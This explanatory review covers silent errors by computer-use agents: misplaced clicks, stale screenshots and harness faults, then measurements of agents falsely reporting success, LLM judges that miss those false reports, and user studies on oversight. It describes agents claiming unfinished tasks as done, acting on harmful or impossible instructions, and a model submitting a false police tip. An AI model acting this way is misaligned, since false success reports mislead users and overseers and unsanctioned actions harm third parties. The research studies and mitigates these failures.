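The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on three benchmarks. A second model read the record of each run and labelled the failures, and it could give one run several labels. On OSWorld, which has 316 desktop tasks, the shares were 82.6% for cognitive failure, 73.1% for misread screens, 67.1% for hidden operations and 27.5% for grounding errors. On 50 web tasks from WebForge, grounding errors were the most common kind at 70.0%, while the share for hidden operations was 8.0%. On AgentNetBench, which scores single actions on recorded screenshots, misread screens were the most common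 at 45.1%.

The difference between desktop and web makes sense because desktop programs keep many commands in menus and behind shortcuts, while web pages usually show their controls but put many small ones close together.

These shares come from a weak agent, which completed 18.3% of the OSWorld tasks and 2.0% of the WebForge tasks. A stronger model may well fail in different proportions. The labels also don't separate silent errors from obvious ones. The formula in the wrong column is a silent error because the spreadsheet accepts it in either place. A click that changes nothing can still be mistaken for a success. In one run, the agent had to play a video stream in the media player VLC. It opened the correct window but missed the Play button and treated the task as complete.

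Irrelevant detail seems to make it harder for the agent to locate the right control. When the researchers gave the agent full screenshots from earlier, similar tasks, misread screens fell slightly, to 69.6%, but grounding errors rose to 36.1% and hidden operations to 78.8%. They then replaced the full screenshots with small crops around the relevant controls, narrowed the search for useful examples and added examples of how to recover from mistakes. Misread screens then fell to 32.3% and grounding errors to 22.5%.

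### Clicks that miss

Most tests of grounding give the model one plain description of each screen element, such as "Click the Pictures icon". People and planning models may describe the same icon differently, such as the one between "Table" and "Online Pictures". *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still find the element when the description changes.

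The test used one element from each of 100 Windows screenshots, favouring elements that were easy to confuse with their neighbours. GPT-4.1 wrote several descriptions of each element, by appearance, position or both. After automatic checks and a manual review, 1,712 descriptions remained, or about 17 per element. A model missed if the point it returned lay outside the box around the element.

The table shows five of the twelve models. For the "reworded" column, the researchers added spelling mistakes, synonyms and paraphrases to the clearest descriptions. For the "smaller window" column, they placed the original screenshot as a window on a desktop background. ScreenSpot-Pro is a widely used grounding benchmark.

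| Model | Misses, varied descriptions | Misses, reworded | Misses, smaller window | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 13.5% | 3.0% | 33.1% | 36.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 2.5% | 38.9% | 61.6% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 22.6% | 1.3% | 39.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.4% | 2.7% | 54.8% | 47.6% |
| Jedi-7B | 77.4% | 7.6% | 87.9% | 39.5% |

Typos and synonyms caused few misses, so wording was probably not the main difficulty. The models did worse when a description identified an element by its position relative to others. Zooming in on the element did not clearly help. A high benchmark score was also a poor predictor of accuracy. UI-TARS beat Operator by 25 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but missed more often when the descriptions varied.

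Jandial and colleagues also built an agent that searches for descriptions that make a model fail. It studies the descriptions the model handled correctly, writes harder ones, and repeats this up to ten times. They ran it on 50 screenshots against two models, UGround-V1-7B and ShowUI-2B. A manual check found that up to 84% of the failure-causing descriptions it returned were valid, which is not the rate at which the models miss. Of the descriptions that made UGround-V1-7B fail, 12.5% also made Operator fail and 34.4% made UI-TARS fail.

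These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best scored 61.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Newer models probably score higher, but a test with one description per element can't show whether they have overcome this weakness. The miss rates were also measured on deliberately confusing elements, and they combine clicks on empty space with clicks on a neighbouring button, although only clicks on a neighbouring button are likely to cause a silent error.

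### A screen that changes before the click

Even a perfectly aimed click can hit the wrong thing if the screen changes first. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe an example from the home page of Forbes:

1. The agent takes a screenshot after the page first loads. The link it needs is in plain view.
2. The model spends several seconds choosing the next action.
3. Meanwhile, an advertisement finishes loading and covers part of the link.
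4. The model returns coordinates that are correct for the screenshot.
5. The click lands on the advertisement, and the browser opens the advertiser's page.

No component has malfunctioned, so the agent gets no error message. A person would probably notice the advertisement and move the mouse, but the agent doesn't get a new screenshot until after the click.

The delay between an agent's screenshot and its action is often long enough for the target to move. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks and found an average delay of 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. In 6.51 seconds, a target drifting at only 4 pixels per second would move 26 pixels, enough for a click to miss a small icon. Most buttons jump rather than drift, for example when a banner loads, and a click can miss if the jump happens during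 the delay.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, measured the effect directly. They record when the screen changes, when the agent receives a new screenshot, when it commits to an action and when the program receives that action. This lets them distinguish four failures:

- *Missed*: something relevant appears and disappears before the agent can observe it.
- *Stale*: a newer screenshot is available, but the agent acts on an older one.
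- *Invalidated*: the action is correct when the agent commits to it, but the screen changes before the program receives it.
- *Late*: the action arrives after the opportunity has passed.

The Forbes click is stale if a screenshot showing the advertisement was available before the agent committed to the click, and invalidated if the advertisement appeared afterwards.

Chen and Wang ran five small tasks under three conditions. In *Paused*, the screen stays still until the agent acts. In *Replay*, the agent receives changing screenshots, but an action that was correct at the start still counts. In *Live*, the action must be correct when it arrives. One task was to click a balloon drifting at 8 pixels per second. The agent succeeded every time in Paused and Replay and never in Live, although its clicks arrived before the deadline.

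To separate the effect of old information from that of slow responses, the researchers kept the model call and timings the same and changed only which screenshot supplied the coordinates. At speeds of 4 to 16 pixels per second, clicks based on the first screenshot always missed, and clicks based on the latest one always hit.

They also compared three ways for the agent to respond to a change: keep its original action, call the model again with a new screenshot, or keep the planned operation and update only the click position or typed text. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

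| Change on the screen | Keep the action | Call the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

A second model call works if the screen has stopped changing, but it more than doubled the delay in the balloon and login-code tasks, and a balloon that keeps moving will have moved again by the time the new answer arrives. Updating the position took about a millisecond, but it cannot help when the correct operation has changed, as in a fifth task where a trading signal reversed while the model was deciding. The updates also relied on code written for each task, so this is not yet a general solution.

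The zeros in the table do not show how often stale clicks happen in everyday use, because the researchers timed the changes to occur during the delay. Some of these failures would also not be silent. For example, a login page should reject an expired code.

Other work addresses missed and late actions. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026) traces many failures to taking only one screenshot per action, so the agent cannot see what happens between screenshots. Adding a separate component that monitored the screen and described changes in text made most of the study's dynamic tasks solvable across eight models. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) found that preparing possible responses beforehand helped, but acting earlier did not if the model still had to generate its answer while the opportunity was open.

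### Coordinates or page elements

Whether an action lands on the right element depends heavily on how the agent specifies its target. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial and five real web pages that changed while the agent was working. The seven agents that clicked at screen coordinates failed in all 14 cases. The other three tied each action to an element in the page's code, and they passed all five cases in which the layout changed. With this method, the action follows the element if it moves, and if the element disappears, the action usually fails visibly instead of silently landing on something else.

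This did not protect the three agents when the data changed. In one case, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The agent read a price of $500, the price rose to $700 during the delay, and the agent clicked the correct "buy" button. All ten agents failed every case of this kind.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents that clicked at coordinates. The check records changes to the page while the model is deciding, and if there are any, it cancels the action and alerts the user. The agent had failed in all 14 cases without the check, but none went wrong in ten runs each once it was added. Warning the agent in the prompt about page changes made no difference.

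The check added less than 0.05 seconds per action and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds in which a change could still go unnoticed. Its weakness is false alarms, since an advertisement refreshing in a corner can also stop a harmless click. The researchers did not measure how often this happens, but users might soon find the interruptions tiresome on busy pages.

### Faults in the software between model and screen

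The surrounding software can also alter or misdirect a correct action that the model chose from an up-to-date screen. For example, the agent's own status panel blocked the WhatsApp click, a case from the October 2026 study by Shao and colleagues, which covers 16 web, 17 desktop and 7 mobile projects.

To find the 335 confirmed failures, the researchers started with about 2,000 issue reports, filtered them with keywords and a language model, and then reviewed them by hand. This left 208 candidates, half of which the developers had already closed. For the closed reports, the researchers examined the discussions and code changes. For the open ones, they devised 62 tasks and ran each 20 times.

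Within the four phases, they distinguish 11 patterns of failure. Nine in ten projects had at least two of them.

| Phase | Pattern | Projects affected | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Observation hallucination | 33% | The agent acts on an element, or reports a result, that does not exist |
| Observation | Target grounding error | 38% | The software links the intended target to the wrong place or rejects a valid one |
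| Observation | State exposure gap | 18% | The agent's view omits something relevant, such as a window on top |
| Planning | Progress check failure | 65% | The agent repeats steps that change nothing |
| Planning | Escalation boundary failure | 5% | The agent keeps trying at a human-verification page |
| Planning | Context budget overflow | 48% | The input becomes too long for the model |
| Execution | Tool schema mismatch | 63% | The software cannot interpret the model's call |
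| Execution | Parameter semantics error | 25% | The software changes what a value means |
| Execution | Missing execution preconditions | 33% | The software acts before the right window or field is ready |
| Feedback | Temporal feedback mismatch | 20% | The software reports success too early |
| Feedback | Lifecycle propagation failure | 58% | A window or session ends, but the agent gets no usable error |

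Many of these failures, such as crashes and endless loops, are easy to notice. But 86.6% involved an incorrect result, including the 119 cases without a fail-stop signal. Three of the patterns show how that can happen.

In a parameter semantics error, the model makes a valid call, but the software changes a value before executing the call. The desktop agent autoMate replaced a requested scroll of 200 pixels with its own setting of 500. Another agent, pywinassistant, added irrelevant text to a short search query. Checking the model's output would not reveal either error, because the software made the change afterward.

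When a precondition isn't met, an agent performs the right action in the wrong place. The web agent gemini-browser reused an old search bar between queries, and AppAgent, which operates phones, typed before selecting the chat field. Most text fields accept almost anything, so these mistakes may not cause an error.

A temporal feedback mismatch occurs when an agent receives a success report before the screen shows the action's result. The computer-use agent cua reported success for key presses before the operating system had redrawn the screen, so the next screenshot still showed the old state. The agent might then press the key again, and a repeated "submit" could place a second order.

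Small technical differences can also move a click. The desktop agent Clevrr-Computer always gave the model a screen size of 1920 × 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. A wrong screen size can shift every click. In UI-TARS-desktop, two components rounded coordinates by different rules, though a one-pixel difference will rarely matter.

### Finding missing checks in the code

In most of these faults, the code acts without first checking that the agent's picture of the screen is still right. Shao and colleagues built MalvaGuard, a tool that searches for these missing checks before a developer releases the software. It finds places in the code or prompts where the agent reads the screen, performs an action or receives feedback. It then looks nearby for a suitable safeguard, such as a check that the screen changed after a click. If it finds none, it issues a warning and suggests what kind of check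 to add.

The researchers tested MalvaGuard on 20 other applications in which they had confirmed 112 defects by hand. The tool flagged 497 places in the code and grouped them into 150 suspected defects. Of these, 86 were real, which gives

precision = 86 ÷ 150 = 57.3%

recall = 86 ÷ 112 = 76.8%

A developer would therefore dismiss about three false warnings for every four real ones, which is tolerable for a review before release. The recall figure covers only defects the researchers had found, so the share of all defects detected could be lower.

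MalvaGuard found every known parameter semantics error, because the missing check belongs beside the faulty code. It was less successful with grounding errors and missing preconditions, where the relevant code is often spread over several files. In the web agent skyvern, it correctly flagged a function that performed an action and immediately marked it as completed without rechecking the page. It also flagged a harmless 0.3-second pause in the same program, because it failed to identify the pause as part of a recovery procedure. MalvaGuard examines code rather than individual clicks, so it cannot detect when an advertisement has just covered a button.

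### Replacing clicks with functions

A control's label may not be enough to identify what it does. In Van Dam's example, a "Cancel" button might close a pop-up or abandon a purchase. *From Imperative to Declarative* describes a similar problem in Microsoft Word, where the same colour square changes the colour of the text, its outline or its underline, depending on which menu the user opened. An agent that clicks the correct shade of blue in the wrong menu can colour the underline instead of the text without getting an error.

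The study tested whether agents do better if they can name the result they want and leave the clicking to other software. To make the background of every slide blue in PowerPoint, an ordinary agent must click through six controls, from "Design" to "Apply to All". With the new interface, the model names only "Blue" and "Apply to All", using identifiers that distinguish this "Blue" from the others. The software uses a map of the program's menus to work out the path. The interface's other functions set a scroll bar to a given position, select lines of text or read the contents of a cell.

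The researchers compared this interface with an agent confined to the visible controls, running each of 27 tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint three times. With GPT-5, the interface raised the success rate from 44.4% to 74.1% and cut the average number of model calls in successful runs from 8.16 to 4.61. Giving the confined agent the map without the functions did not help (42.0%), so the improvement came from the functions rather than from knowledge of the menus.

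Most of the errors that disappeared were mechanical. The agent confined to visible controls failed in 45 of 81 runs. In 14 of these, it could not find or reach the right control, and in 7 it mishandled a compound action such as dragging. With the functions, 21 runs failed, about 4 of them because of a misread screen or a mistake in the map. The other 17 were failures of understanding, mostly the ambiguous tasks and misunderstood controls described earlier. A function that reliably presses "subscript" doesn't help if the model misidentifies the text that the command will affect.

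The sample is small, and the researchers counted failed tasks, not silent errors. The interface also needs a map of each application. Making one took up to three hours of computer time and about a day and a half of human work, and each map applies to only one version of the program. The map may also miss button names that change during use, as when entering certain text in Word's "Find and Replace" window changes "Next" to "Go To".

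The functions may also introduce their own silent errors. If a window is in the way, the software closes it by pressing "OK" if it can, and otherwise tries "Close" and "Cancel". The researchers chose this order to avoid losing changes, but it could also save a change the agent meant to abandon.

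## How often do agents finish wrongly and report success?

A wrong click or value does less harm if the agent notices it and tells the user before the task ends. Three studies from 2026 measured how often agents report success despite such errors, by comparing the end of each run with the program's actual state. Their figures range from 3% to 94%, partly because the percentages have different denominators.

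### One set of runs, three percentages

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, with these invented results:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task and reports success | 40 | 90 |
| Fails but reports success | 30 | 9 |
| Fails and admits it | 30 | 1 |
| False success as a share of all tasks | 30% | 9% |
| False success as a share of failures | 50% | 90% |
| False success as a share of success reports | 43% | 9% |

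Agent A's 30 false successes are 30% of its 100 tasks, 50% of its 60 failures and 43% of its 70 success reports. A user deciding whether to give the agent a task needs the share of all tasks, but once the agent reports success, the user needs the share of success reports.

The share of failures that are silent doesn't show how often an agent fails. Agent B's share is worse (90% against 50%), but it is much safer to use because it fails less often.

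### Desktop tasks

*Beyond Sequential Interaction* tested ParaGUI, a system in which one model plans the work and up to five others carry it out, each on its own Ubuntu desktop. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the planning, and ByteDance's Seed-1.8 operated the screens. The benchmark, ParaGUIBench, has 233 tasks, such as answering questions from web pages or files, shopping in test stores and editing office documents. Fixed rules check the answer or the final state, such as the contents of a shopping cart or the values in a saved spreadsheet. The agent's own report does not affect the score.

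ParaGUI completed 108 tasks and failed 125. In 111 of the failures (89%), it gave a final answer and reported success. In the other 14, it gave up openly or ran out of steps.

Those 111 runs are 48% of all tasks. If ParaGUI also reported success on the 108 tasks it completed, which seems likely, about 51% of its success reports were false.

In some of the 111 false reports of success, the agent had answered a question wrongly rather than made a wrong change. The benchmark includes 77 questions, such as how many 2024 issues of *Science* had a fish on the cover, and these account for 41 of the 125 failures. At least 70 of the false reports therefore came from tasks that required the agent to change something.

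The researchers read the record of each failed run and assigned it one main cause:

| Cause | Cases | Share of the 111 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker's mistake on the screen | 59 | 53% | A worker searches too literally and reports that an existing item is missing |
| Poor division of the task | 20 | 18% | Each worker bookmarks the cheapest item in its own store, and nobody compares the stores |
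| Poor combination of the results | 13 | 12% | The planner merges correct results into a wrong answer |
| Premature claim of success | 19 | 17% | A worker reports an unsolved subtask as solved |

The largest group includes misclicks and misread values. The planner cannot easily catch them because it receives the workers' written summaries but no screenshots. In one run, a worker tried to select some spreadsheet cells by dragging but moved them instead. It noticed and corrected the mistake, but the saved files still failed the check. All four workers reported success, and the planner answered "Done".

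The 33 cases of poor division or combination are specific to systems that split up a task, but single agents also make silent errors. When Seed-1.8 worked alone, it failed 168 tasks. Many of its runs stopped early, and in most of those it gave a confident wrong answer rather than admitting failure.

### Personal apps and customer service

Advani measured false success in two settings without a graphical interface. In one, AppWorld, agents write code that calls functions in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it can write "success" or "fail" into a status field, and automated tests check whether the apps' data changed as the task required. Both the claim and the outcome are structured data, so nobody has to interpret the agent's wording.

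When agents failed and explicitly reported a status, they reported success 75.8% of the time. The rate ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeek Coder. The 75.8% figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never wrote "fail". All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

The 75.8% also leaves out runs that stopped without writing any status. The two designs made 3,510 runs in total:

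- 1,425 false successes
- 589 true successes
- 454 admitted failures
- 1,042 runs without a status

Agents falsely reported success in 41% of all runs, and 71% of their success reports were false. Among failed runs, the share reported as successes falls from 76% to 49% if runs without a status count as failures, which is reasonable because those agents stopped partway.

The second setting was tau2-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an airline, a shop or a telecom company for help. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one. Advani analysed 9,876 published runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. To find claims of success, Advani searched the last message of each failed run for phrases such as "has been processed". The resulting labels matched a manual review of 200 failures 91.5% of the time.

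Of the 1,730 failures, 616 (36%) were false successes, 753 were reported honestly and 361 were unclear. But these agents completed 82% of their tasks, so false successes were only 6% of all runs. Assuming that every completed task ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the clear claims of success were false. A customer could therefore have trusted a claim of success from these agents far more than a user of the AppWorld agents could.

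False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The share also varied by type of business, from 3% for the telecom company to 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state, which may discourage or expose false claims. But telecom is a single domain with only 15 false successes, so something else about its tasks could explain the low rate.

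### Websites that mislead the agent

In September 2026, Yin and colleagues published a test of newer agents on 519 browser tasks. Each agent attempted every task twice, once on an ordinary copy of a website and once on a copy altered to include problems such as decoy records, temporary server errors and false success messages. A competent user could still detect each problem and complete the task. As in the other studies, a program judged the result, in this case using the server's data.

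Three of the study's categories cover runs in which the agent declared the task finished but failed the check:

- *Misleading success* (1,454 runs): a required change is missing, and the agent's last piece of reasoning contains a word such as "saved", "submitted" or "done".
- *Premature completion* (433 runs): a required change is missing, but the reasoning contains no such word.
- *Silent overreach* (336 runs): the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone.

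The rule for "misleading success" checks only the agent's own words, so the label doesn't show that the page deceived the agent. The rule also relies on a keyword search, which treats "not saved" the same as "saved". The combined total of 1,887 runs with a missing change is therefore more reliable than the split between the first two categories.

The counts come from 3,037 failed runs on altered sites. The remaining 814 runs ended in repeated actions or an early collapse. The researchers excluded another 432 failures, most of which ended without any declaration. Across all failed runs, including those excluded, the agents declared the task finished about 64% of the time.

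Six of the nine agents received the structure of each page as text, and three saw only screenshots. Three models were used in both groups, which allows a direct comparison. In the table, a false completion is a run that falls into any of the three categories above. All figures are for altered sites. The shares of all runs and of failures are approximate, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Input | Tasks passed | False completions, share of all runs | Share of failures | Share of completion reports |
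|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text | 45% | 54% | 97% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Screenshots | 13% | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text | 35% | 64% | 98% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | Screenshots | 6% | 46% | 49% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Text | 32% | 36% | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Screenshots | 16% | 29% | 34% | 65% |

When a screenshot agent declared a task finished, it was wrong more often than a text agent was. The screenshot agents still look better on the first two measures of false completion because they often got stuck before they could finish. Repeated actions or similar breakdowns made up 57% of their classified failures, compared with 7% for the text agents.

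Silent overreach made up 18% of the text agents' classified failures and less than 1% of the screenshot agents'. Screenshot agents rarely got as far as making every requested change, so their lower share doesn't show that they are more careful. The two groups also ran on different software, so the type of input may not explain all of the difference.

The six text agents were wrong in 54–85% of the runs they declared finished, depending on the agent. Four of them declared 99–100% of their runs finished whether or not they had succeeded, so their declarations gave almost no information about success. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs finished, but 55% and 58% of those declarations were still false.

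False completions should be less common on ordinary websites, since the alterations cut the text agents' pass rates by 22.9 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 72% of the tasks on the unaltered sites, so false completions can't have exceeded 28% of its runs there. Human participants also failed some of the altered tasks, passing 66% of a 140-task subset at the first attempt and 75% when they repeated the task.

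### Why the agent does not notice

An agent's record of its own run contains the actions it issued but may contain little about their effects. If the agent doesn't check the effects, it can easily treat an issued action as a completed one, as with the missed Play button in VLC.

More reasoning does not necessarily prevent false success. Advani read the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest rate of false success in the customer-service tasks. Without checking the database, the model tended to reason that its action should have worked, and then told the customer that it had. Its reasoning in these runs averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for the other models.

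In AppWorld, agents that falsely claimed success had typically read a lot of data, such as a list of payments or liked songs, and then written "success" without modifying anything. Agents claimed success in 88% of failed runs on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. The agents that claimed success seem to have stopped too early to discover the problem.

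In other runs, the agent had false evidence of success. The six text agents failed 70% of the 504 runs in which Yin and colleagues used false confirmations, with individual failure rates from 62% to 94%. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to a shop. It submitted the form, received a false confirmation and declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status.

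Trusting a confirmation message is sensible on most websites, because the message is nearly always true. False confirmations appeared in 16% of the altered runs, which is surely far more often than on real sites. The result therefore shows that agents seldom check confirmations, but it doesn't show that they often encounter false ones.

An agent may also focus on how to carry out a step without checking whether it should. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) call this *execution-first bias*. They describe it as one form of *blind goal-directedness*, a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context.

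The study tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks, 30 for each of three kinds of trap. In some tasks, a harmless instruction becomes harmful in context, as when a user asks the agent to share meeting notes that also contain private remarks. Others leave out a detail the agent needs. The rest are contradictory or impossible, such as creating a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk.

On average, the models showed an intention to take the undesired action in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. Both are shares of all tasks, and neither depends on whether the agent reported success. The averages for the three kinds of trap were:

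| Trap | Showed the intention | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Missing or ambiguous detail | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goal | 87.4% | 28.9% |

The tasks with missing details are the closest to ordinary silent errors. In one, the user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without reading it, and that script deleted all the files. The script ran as written, so there was no error to report.

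A low completion rate could reflect weak ability. Llama-3.2-11B showed the intention in 88.8% of tasks but carried it out in only 17.7%, because it often couldn't operate the desktop well enough. Claude Opus 4 showed the intention least often, in 63.3% of tasks, and carried it out in 38.9%.

Shayegani and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke this behaviour and refined them in trial runs, so the rates don't apply to everyday requests. The 80.8% rate is for blind goal-directedness in general. The researchers identified execution-first bias by reading individual runs and did not count it separately.

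Prompting agents to pause and reflect before each step reduced the problem but did not remove it. The rate of intention fell from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. Some agents recognised the danger and continued anyway. One wrote that a file permission was insecure, recommended a safer one, and then set the insecure one.

### Why a model that reads the transcript makes the same mistake

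A developer might have a second language model judge from the record of each run whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on 295 customer-service runs, with prompts that included a checklist and a turn-by-turn review. The best result was an AUROC of 0.64. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

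The judges relied on the same weak evidence as the agents. A transcript of a false success often ends with a confident statement such as "your refund has been processed", and the judges took such statements as a sign of completion. Among failed runs, three of the judges rated those with confident endings 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those that ended with an admission of failure.

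Removing the final message raised the score of one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.58 to 0.64. No judge scored above 0.64 even when given the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. So missing information about the task can't fully explain the low scores, and the judges also made poor use of the information they had.

AppWorld agents write no closing message, but the judges did no better there. They scored at most 0.54 at telling false successes from admitted failures. They tended to treat a long series of function calls as a sign of success, even if none of the calls changed anything. With a prompt that included the rule that reading data can't complete a task that requires a change, GPT-4o improved from 0.39 to 0.54, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse.

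Transcripts do contain clues to false success. Advani also trained simple classifiers on word and call patterns from runs with known outcomes. On tasks outside the training data, one classifier scored 0.83 for customer service and 0.95 for AppWorld. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and its accuracy dropped to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The classifier had learned how false successes tend to look in one setting, and it did not check the database to confirm the outcome.

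The judge that Shayegani and colleagues used had more information. At each step it received a text description of the elements on the screen and the agent's reasoning and actions, and its prompt explained what to look for in each task. It agreed with human reviewers in 93.75% of cases on a sample of 48 runs. This result isn't directly comparable, because the judge checked for signs of a known trap rather than for a change missing from a database.

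### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the incident.

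Two days after the notification, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have". Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

The case fits the general definition of a silent error. Anthropic did not want the action, but it took effect when the website accepted and stored the tip. The spam label was a warning of sorts, though it stayed in the website's records and did not alert the company or the police.

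This is a less clear-cut error than the payment to Robin, because the model did not misread a name or a value. Its instructions let it choose its own task, and it chose one it should not have carried out on a live police website. Submitting the form would count as a success under Althoubi's narrower definition, which compares the effect with the action as written. If the model reported that it had submitted the form, the report would be true, so it would not be a false success either.

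## Why do users miss these errors?

When an agent wrongly reports success, the user is often the last person who could catch the mistake. Laboratory studies suggest that users often miss it, even when checking is their only job. In one experiment, people accepted 22 of 48 wrong answers from a computer-use agent. In another, programmers left 43 of 71 hidden defects in an agent's code. Most of them did check, by reading logs, opening screenshots and running tests, but they often looked in the wrong place or saw evidence of the mistake without recognising it.

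### Supervising an agent while doing other things

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. Magentic-UI shows users its plan, a text log of its actions, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. It also prompts the user for approval before doing anything irreversible.

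In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once because the researchers wanted to see how people check an agent while busy. Participants could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. The counts below exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong attempts | What typically went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The cart lacked an item that the log included |
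| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetiser section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent could not find the youth price and estimated it |

In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart on the website held only two. Looking at the browser would have revealed the mistake.

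The aquarium error was harder to see. The agent estimated the youth price in six attempts, but only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three ended up with the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching. The researchers counted the residency assumption as an error only if the participant had asked for something else.

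A total such as "you will save $100" doesn't show the guess it is based on. Users have to read the log to find it, but nine of the 12 participants found the logs and screenshots long, repetitive or hard to follow. Several checked the details only when the final answer seemed odd, and a wrong total can look normal. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

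The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, and they scored the person and the agent together. Some participants noticed a problem but could not get the agent to fix it. The 10 wrong attempts therefore don't mean that people miss 10 out of every 12 errors.

### Three ways to shorten the log

Shorter summaries seem an obvious remedy, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three for their second study:

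- *Flowchart*: the agent's main actions as boxes, in order.
- *Citation*: a short written justification of the answer, with links to the relevant screenshots.
- *Specification*: a checklist of what the answer must satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

Participants judged finished answers to factual questions. For each design, they saw one right answer and two wrong ones, and they could still open the full log.

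| Design | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The ranking is weak evidence because each design had different questions and the percentages for wrong answers are based on about 23 judgements each. Participants could also reply that they had too little information, and the researchers counted that reply as correct for some questions.

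Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread one page, and a flowchart shows the plan much more clearly than the misreading. With the specification, by contrast, some participants could not connect the separate items to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full log more often than with the other designs.

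Participants liked the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. Unlike a list of actions, it shows the user the choices the agent made without asking.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the user to the matching place in the log and the screenshots.

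Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, when the user recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
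| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
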